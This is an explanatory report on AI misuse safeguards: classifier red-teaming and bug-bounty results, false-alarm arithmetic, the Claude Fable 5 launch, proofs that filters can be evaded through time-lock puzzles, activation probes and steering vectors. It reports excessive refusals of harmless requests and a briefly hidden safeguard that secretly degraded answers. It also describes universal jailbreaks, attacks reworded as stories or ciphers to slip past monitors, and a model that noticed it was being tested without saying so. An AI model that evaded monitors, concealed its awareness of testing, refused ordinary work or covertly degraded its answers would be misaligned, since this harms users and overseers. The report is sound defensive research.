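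### What red-teaming found

The 2025 paper's two best-known results come from different systems. In the first, 183 active participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded prototype model to answer ten questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use.

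The second system, trained to block chemical-weapons information, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It let through fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the same model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Those attempts came from an automated test, not from people adapting to the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject.

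Cunningham and colleagues then developed a production system in which an activation probe, which takes little compute, checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. In December 2025 they ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic without acting on its results. It flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it increases compute use by about 1%.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. The first figure is an increase in refusals per conversation in a small sample, while the second is the share of individual queries refused. The two systems also used different policies and guarded different models. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

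They measure robustness mainly by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on production traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
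| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Activation probe, then a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The four attacks that did this against the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

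The final system is probably harder to break, but the vulnerability counts are too small to estimate how much harder. If the oldest and newest designs were equally easy to break, and every attempt were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through the series.

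The third system in the table is a better reason for caution. No attack submitted to the bounty got the system to answer all of the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty turns up no successful attack, that is evidence that attacks are hard to find, but people with more time or better tools may still find one.

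Some failures occur outside the classifier. One apparent universal jailbreak in the 2025 bounty turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response. Operators therefore need to test the whole system that blocks flagged text.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the rest.

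| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 50,000 | About 99,949,000 |

Suppose a guard reads 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, only 900 of its 50,900 flags are correct, or about one in 57. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, there would be 380,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 423 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the guard could flag only one harmless exchange in about 111,000. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would barely help, because it would add only 90 correct flags.

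How much false flags matter depends on what the company does with flagged exchanges. If the software reroutes flagged requests, about one harmless exchange in 2,000 gets a weaker answer, which many companies would accept. If the company closes the account behind every flag, 98% of those decisions are wrong. If people review the flags at five minutes each, the work takes about 4,200 hours, more than two years for one full-time employee.

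False alarms are also more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. In the example above, if all 50,000 false alarms came from one million chemistry exchanges, the false-positive rate for those exchanges would be 5%, a hundred times the average.

Information about the user can change the base rate. A flagged virology question from a verified research institute is more likely to be legitimate than the same question from a new account with a history of blocked requests. Anthropic lists account trust signals among the ways it tries to reduce false alarms on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models. Using these signals helps legitimate users but gives attackers a reason to steal or imitate trusted accounts.

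### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch announcement describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. The system sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the requests would be harmless. The figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers covered much broader subjects.

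Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss harmful requests. It also means that someone who gets slightly past them may reach only harmless material.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, the response to a flag depends on how people use the model. In Anthropic's apps, the request automatically goes to the weaker model. For developers who call the model from their own software, the default is to block the request and state the reason, but they can choose to have it rerouted instead. If a developer doesn't handle these blocks, an otherwise working product may sometimes return no answer.

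Users may not know what set off a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A flag can switch the conversation to a weaker model, where it stays until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger another switch. To discourage organised attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It limits these charges to the categories with the fewest false alarms, but users still pay if a harmless request is flagged in one of those categories.

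### False alarms and hidden restrictions

Complaints began within a day. When a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the system switched to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer a day or so later (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

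A fourth safeguard, described in the original system card, caused more anger. It would make Fable 5's answers to requests about developing leading AI models worse without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's passage on this safeguard, which lists changing the prompt, applying steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics replied that researchers could no longer trust any of the model's answers about AI development, since a poor answer might be deliberate.

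One argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible block shows an attacker where the boundary lies. But false alarms from a hidden safeguard are almost impossible to find, because the people affected don't know to complain. Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the restriction visible. According to the system card's list of changes for June 11, these requests now go to an Opus model, like other flagged requests. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

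### How well the cybersecurity guard held up

Fable 5's cybersecurity guard combines an activation probe with a trained language-model classifier. According to the system card, the guard flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. It flagged them after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before the guard stopped it. Nobody was trying to evade the guard in that test.

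In a harder test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete short hacking tasks, and could rewind the conversation and try again after a block. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. In a public bug bounty, participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by a similar guard, but couldn't automate their attempts or rewind after a block. They made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, although two attacks worked on single tasks.

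The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made faster progress. Its testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours, and about two days later they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Before the launch, they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. These results fit Anthropic's stated expectation that the guard should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

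The bypass that led to the export controls in June was less serious than the government's response suggested. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws Fable 5 found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only the safety margin. It has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could discover the method.

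### Retraining the biology guard

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, loosening the policy, or training a classifier that applies the same policy more accurately. Raising the threshold alone lets more harmful requests through. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology guard in August 2026, it changed both the policy and the classifier. It wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them.

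The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, and people asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

The 85% figure measures the drop in requests the guard diverts, not any change in the share of harmful requests it catches. Anthropic checked that the new guard still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement gives no numbers for this. The announcement also doesn't separate the effect of the more permissive policy from that of the better classifier. If most of the previously diverted requests were harmless health questions, the policy change could account for much of the drop.

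Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, after further changes in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. A better classifier may never be enough for scientists whose work resembles the restricted content, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. Anthropic addresses this with a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards.

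### A proof that some filters must fail

Companies want a guard to be much cheaper to run than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can defeat a guard completely. Their main theorem starts with any source of varied, harmless prompts. It shows that there exist a language model and a second source of prompts such that

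- prompts from the second source make the model produce harmful output, and
- no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the two sources.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only after a long calculation. The standard example asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r over and over, t times, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short.

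With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60, and can reach the same answer by a shortcut: 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long and a very large t. In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks ordinary. Unlike the model, the filter does not run long enough to solve the puzzle.

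Three related theorems cover stronger filters, but each needs an extra condition. A filter is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the filter reads | Which filters fail | Cryptographic assumption | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | None |
| Prompts | Any efficient filter | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
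| Prompts | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption exists | The model has a secret key, and the attacker knows the matching public key |
| Prompts and responses | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | No efficient test can recognise the harm in the response |

Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. Ball and colleagues also show that letting a filter rewrite prompts doesn't always solve the problem. That result depends on watermarks (hidden statistical marks in text) that survive the rewriting.

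None of this gives a catch rate for Fable 5's guard or any other. Ball and colleagues prove that a vulnerable model exists, not that every model is vulnerable, and they concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. That model contains a procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles, which ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce. A guard that catches 20% of real attacks and one that catches 99.9% could both fail against it.

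The theorem about responses is even further from current practice. A classifier or an expert can often recognise plain instructions for making a weapon, but the theorem concerns harm that no efficient test can recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. As models take on more complicated work, more of their output may be this hard to judge.

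Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses, because some have later been exploited in practice. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million through contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, using a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Ball and colleagues' theorems rule out any general guarantee that an outside filter can make an arbitrary, untrusted model safe, and they conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. An activation probe has that access and can draw on the model's own computation. If the model solves a hidden puzzle, the solution has to pass through its activations, although a simple probe might not recognise it.

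## Detecting harmful exchanges from the model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the vectors a model computes while it processes text, instead of the text. The model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe can check every token of every conversation with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text guard with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

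### Building a linear probe

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect prompts or whole conversations and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the frozen model on them and save every token's activation at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant.
4. Pool the token scores into a single score for the text.
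5. Use separate examples to choose the threshold above which the system acts.

For a token with activation x, the probe computes

z = w · x + b

and σ(z) is its estimate of the probability of harm. If an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had learned weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, then z would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the estimate would be 0.82. The labels apply to whole texts, so developers usually fit the weights to the pooled score. The weights suit only the model that produced the activations, and an update to that model can make the probe stale.

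An even simpler method skips the regression. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) took ten pairs of texts, each with one text that obeys a rule and one that breaks it, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with the resulting direction. On a small Llama model, the direction carried over to new subjects better than the score threshold did. With one fixed threshold across subjects, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%, so an operator has to refit the threshold for each subject.

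### Pooling scores over a long text

Pooling matters because harm often occupies a small part of a text. Suppose a probe gives these scores to two texts of ten tokens, and flags anything above zero. One text is harmless but contains one alarming word, and the other contains a short harmful request.

| | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean of three neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
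| Harmless | −2, −2, −2, 3, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −1.5 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Harmful | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, 2, 3, 2 | −0.7 | 3 | 2.33 |

The mean misses the harmful request, and the maximum flags both texts. Only the sliding window classifies both correctly. Surrounding each text with 990 more tokens that score −2 changes the means to −1.995 and −1.987, which are nearly identical, and leaves the other two columns unchanged.

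Using the maximum token score can cause false alarms in long texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a stray high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them, and the probe will almost certainly flag it. A window reduces this risk because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together, but it can miss harm that is shorter than the window.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

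A probe that monitors a response as the model generates it has to score every token, although the training label describes the finished exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give weapons instructions. Ordinary log loss is lowest when the probe gives that paragraph a 50% probability of harm, because half the exchanges that start this way are labeled harmful.

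Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so one stray score could not condemn a whole exchange. They also weighted the loss at each position t by how harmful the averaged score z̄ₜ made the text look:

weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In an exchange with averaged scores of −4, −3 and 3, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, compared with 2.37 for a plain average, so the probe is barely penalized for having treated the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.04 for a plain average. This heavier penalty suits a streaming guard, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

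During deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It blends each new score with the previous average, so the software stores only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Removing either change or reading fewer layers made the probe worse. When it read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly matching the result for a text guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text guard did.

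### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied how probes perform when real traffic differs from the training data. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a defender checking code for flaws may ask much the same question as an attacker.

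The training set was small, with roughly 3,200 prompts, almost all of them short. It included 1,928 short attacks and only 41 attacks spread over several turns. The test set covered harder conditions:

- harmless coding prompts padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens
- attacks hidden at the start, near the end or at the very end of similarly long prompts
- harmless security questions that resemble attacks
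- conversations that turn malicious over several turns
- published jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question. This weighting suits a service where attacks are very rare, but it lets a probe have a low overall error while missing many attacks.

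| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
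| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected when a few harmful tokens are averaged with many harmless ones. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still divides by the total weight of all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a single harmful token with 148 times the weight of each harmless one has only 0.02% of the total.

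Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces this weighted average with a maximum. It has several scoring directions, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. It caught almost all the long attacks but raised too many false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The rolling attention probe, which they selected for further tests, is a compromise. It takes the attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and then the highest of these averages:

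score = max over t of (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

Here vⱼ is a token's score and aⱼ is its attention weight. In a ten-token window, the harmful token from the example above has 94% of the weight, regardless of the prompt's length.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better, with a weighted error of 2.38%. But it increased training costs 22-fold, because the activations of million-token prompts don't all fit in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found a design similar to MultiMax.

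The paper's text says its best probes outperform the language models, but in its full results, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro do slightly better than the probes. The uncertainty is large enough that it is fair to call them comparable. Comparable performance is good enough, since a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini's public traffic.

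### Attackers who rewrite their requests

The new designs did much less against deliberate evasion. Kramár and colleagues created the rewritten attacks by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each malicious request into a story. To succeed, a rewrite had to get past the monitor and still produce a harmful answer. A model judged whether that answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request, so a rewrite could not succeed by making the request harmless.

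The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, barely fewer than the ordinary attention probe. One MultiMax variant missed only 3.9%, but it also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, so it was mostly flagging more prompts, harmful or not. The selected probe also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 14% for prompted Flash, perhaps because its training data included so few of them.

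The attacker also did not need to be sophisticated. When Kramár and colleagues let it learn from up to ten failed attempts, it did no better than when it started from scratch each time.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe's mistakes tend to cluster near its threshold, so it makes sense to pay for a closer look only there. Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

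| Probe score | Action |
|---|---|
| At or below τ₁ | Let the request through |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Ask a language model to decide |
| At or above τ₂ | Block the request |

The best cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone. Sending still more cases to Flash made the results worse, because Flash misclassified some cases that the probe had classified correctly and with confidence.

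Kramár and colleagues report sending 8% of cases to Flash in the main text, but about 3% for the same setting in an appendix. If all requests cost the same to check, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. They also report that a cascade can be more accurate than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which implies sending Flash only about 2% of cases. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the error bars overlap for most settings and the researchers compared the thresholds on the test data.

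A cascade can't catch an attack that scores below τ₁, because it never reaches the language model. An operator should therefore set τ₁ by how many attacks it lets through and τ₂ by how many harmless requests it blocks.

The probe in Anthropic's production system, by contrast, can't block an exchange by itself. When it passes an exchange to the text classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused fewer than 1% of those. Averaging the two helps because their errors are more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also describes activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative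 agent and people.

Another way to save money is to have the deployed model judge whether a conversation is harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this by appending a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. The server has already stored the intermediate results for the conversation, so the model only has to process a few extra tokens. On Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also misses some harmful conversations.

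### What activations add to the text

Some information exists only in the activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by randomly adding or subtracting a random vector from a model's activations. A monitor that read the activations could learn to identify whether the vector had been added or subtracted, although the text contained no information about this.

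Coded text is a more practical case. A text guard that can't decode a cipher can't interpret the text, but a model that answers in the cipher has to interpret it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on ordinary models still worked, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%, after the models were fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. A probe can also flag an exchange before the model has written anything, which is useful when software will act on the output immediately.

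The original activations may add little for most exchanges, though. Oldfield and colleagues asked four open models questions that hinted at the answer the user wanted, and trained monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model as it reprocessed the conversation with the wording, format or system prompt changed.

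The monitors with the original activations had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. Changing only the format or system prompt lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, while paraphrasing lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.91. The original activations helped most when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. The best argument for using a probe on ordinary traffic is still that it takes less compute, since reprocessing a conversation means running the whole model again.

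### What a probe may really be reading

A probe trained to detect harmful exchanges can learn to detect their subject instead. If most of the harmful training examples mention pathogens and few of the harmless ones do, the probe can score well by detecting mentions of pathogens. *Segment-Level Coherence* describes this failure in streaming probes, which flagged harmless prompts because of isolated biological terms. Its solution was to train the probe to use evidence from several parts of the text.

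Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors use the rule by changing it and leaving the case alone. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A detector should flag the case, but not if the rule is deleted or replaced with an unrelated one. Deleting or swapping the rules did not change the accuracy of any probe or text guard they tested. On subjects left out of calibration, their probe had an average AUROC of 0.728, the same as a model that only counted words.

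Even when a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that information to produce its answer, because later layers use only part of what the activations contain. One way to check is to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the behaviour changes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) did this with probes for false answers in seven models, and the change corrected the errors in none of them. This shows that a probe can detect an error without providing a way to fix it. It doesn't prove that the models didn't use the information, because the intervention may have been too crude.

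Whether the model uses what the probe reads can matter even to an operator who only wants an alarm, because something may break the correlation the probe relies on. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos made probes less accurate even though the model understood the request just as well. The disturbance was largest at the misspelled token and faded over the following ones. Running the model on a few extra tokens after the prompt and reading the activations at those tokens closed 95% of the accuracy gap.

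### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language, so that an investigator can notice problems nobody had thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

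When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers had to check such findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research roundup, warns that the descriptions contain invented details and that recurring themes are more trustworthy than specifics. The results also depend on the layer. Describing a single activation can take hundreds of tokens, so the method, unlike a probe, takes far too much computation to run on every token.

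Demand for such tools is growing because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

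## Changing behaviour with steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. An operator finds a direction in the activations that is associated with a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and shifts the activations along it while the model runs. The method usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little computing power, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

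### Building the vector

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts or answers that differ in the target behaviour and otherwise match.
2. Run the frozen model on both sets and save the activations at several layers.
3. At each layer, subtract the mean activation of the set without the behaviour from the mean of the set with it.
4. Try different layers and strengths on separate examples, and keep a combination that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text.
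5. At run time, multiply the vector by the chosen strength and add it to each token's activation at the chosen layer.

In symbols, with h as an activation and α as the strength,

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

h_new = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. Sadhu and colleagues built their compliance detector with the same subtraction, but used the result only to score texts.

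*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split 100 test items in half, built a steering vector from one half and tested it on the other. The researchers added the vector at layer 40, about halfway through the network, so that the later layers could act on the change. They turned off random sampling and included a run at zero strength, so that any difference between the outputs came from the vector.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that a direction computed from positive and negative examples could change the sentiment or topic of a model's text. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, a method they called contrastive activation addition. Each pair was a multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, and they took the activations at the letter. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that vectors made this way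 did not always work for open-ended writing. A later method, persona vectors, starts from a written definition of a trait. A language model writes pairs of contrasting prompts and applies each pair to a list of questions, so 5 pairs and 40 questions give 200 differences to average.

Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers later found several such directions, but the original finding helps explain why steering a model for an unrelated purpose can affect its safety.

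### Adding, removing or setting a component

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (2.2, 1.6) for flattering answers and (1, 0) for frank ones. The steering vector v is the difference, (1.2, 1.6). Its length is 2, so the direction of length 1 is d = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product d · h measures how far an activation h extends in the flattering direction. An operator who wants less flattery could

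- subtract v from every activation
- remove the component along d, which is called projection: h − (d · h)d
- set the component to a chosen value c: h + (c − d · h)d

| Operation | Result for (3, 1) | Component along d | Result for (1, −0.5) | Component along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| Subtract v | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | (−0.2, −2.1) | −1.8 |
| Remove the component | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | (0.88, −0.66) | 0 |
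| Set the component to 1 | (2.04, −0.28) | 1 | (1.48, 0.14) | 1 |

Subtraction moves both activations by the same amount, so it leaves some flattery in the first and pushes the second, which had hardly any, far past zero. Projection removes exactly the amount present, but it can't strengthen a behaviour. Setting the component to a target value can strengthen or weaken the behaviour without overshooting, so it is a sensible choice when the operator knows what a typical activation with the behaviour looks like.

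### Building the change into the weights

An operator can make some of these changes permanent. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each token, and the last step in computing that output is usually to multiply some vector x by a weight matrix W. Projection is also a matrix multiplication, by P = I − ddᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Since

P(Wx) = (PW)x

the operator can compute PW once and store it in place of W. Doing this for every matrix that writes to the running total, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, keeps the component along d at zero throughout the model. (If a layer also adds a constant, the operator has to project that too.) The model then needs no extra computation at run time. This is a stronger intervention than projecting at one layer, because it also changes what the earlier layers compute.

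A constant offset doesn't fit into a matrix. Multiplying a matrix by a zero vector always gives zero, and doubling x doubles the result, whereas the offset αv has to be the same for every x. The layer therefore needs a bias, a constant that it adds after the multiplication:

Wx + b, with b = αv

Many open models, including the Llama family, have no biases in these places, so an operator would have to add one.

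Another kind of edit adds a fixed direction d to the output, with a strength that depends on the input x. Adding the matrix dsᵀ to W changes the output by (s · x)d. Projection is the special case s = −Wᵀd. In November 2026, a blog post that attracted wide attention reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights without training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering of this kind. The Qwen model tended to get stuck in loops, so Astra had built a direction from short texts with and without repetition.

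### Steering only when it is needed

A steering vector that is always applied affects every conversation, including the many that need no correction. Conditional steering runs a detector first and applies the vector only if the detector fires. AutoSteer, a system for models that read both images and text, steers only when the input aligns closely enough with a direction associated with unsafe requests.

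Instead of switching steering on at a threshold, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, scale its strength to the estimated risk. They found that models often overlook a dangerous object in a picture when the question itself is innocuous, such as how to make the item shown. Their system adds a short description of the picture and a safety instruction to a copy of the query. It then generates the first few tokens of an answer and measures how similar their probabilities are to those of a typical refusal. If S is that similarity and S₀ is the average similarity on a calibration set, the risk score is

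r = σ(a(S − S₀))

where a is a constant that sets how steeply the score rises. With S₀ = 0.4 and a = 10, a similarity of 0.1 gives a score of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.98. The system steers the original query towards refusal in proportion to this score, so it barely touches most harmless queries. On one seven-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues report an average attack success rate 19.4% lower than with earlier run-time defences.

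Conditional steering depends on the accuracy of its detector. If the detector misses a harmful request, no steering is applied, and if it flags a harmless one, steering pushes the model towards refusing it.

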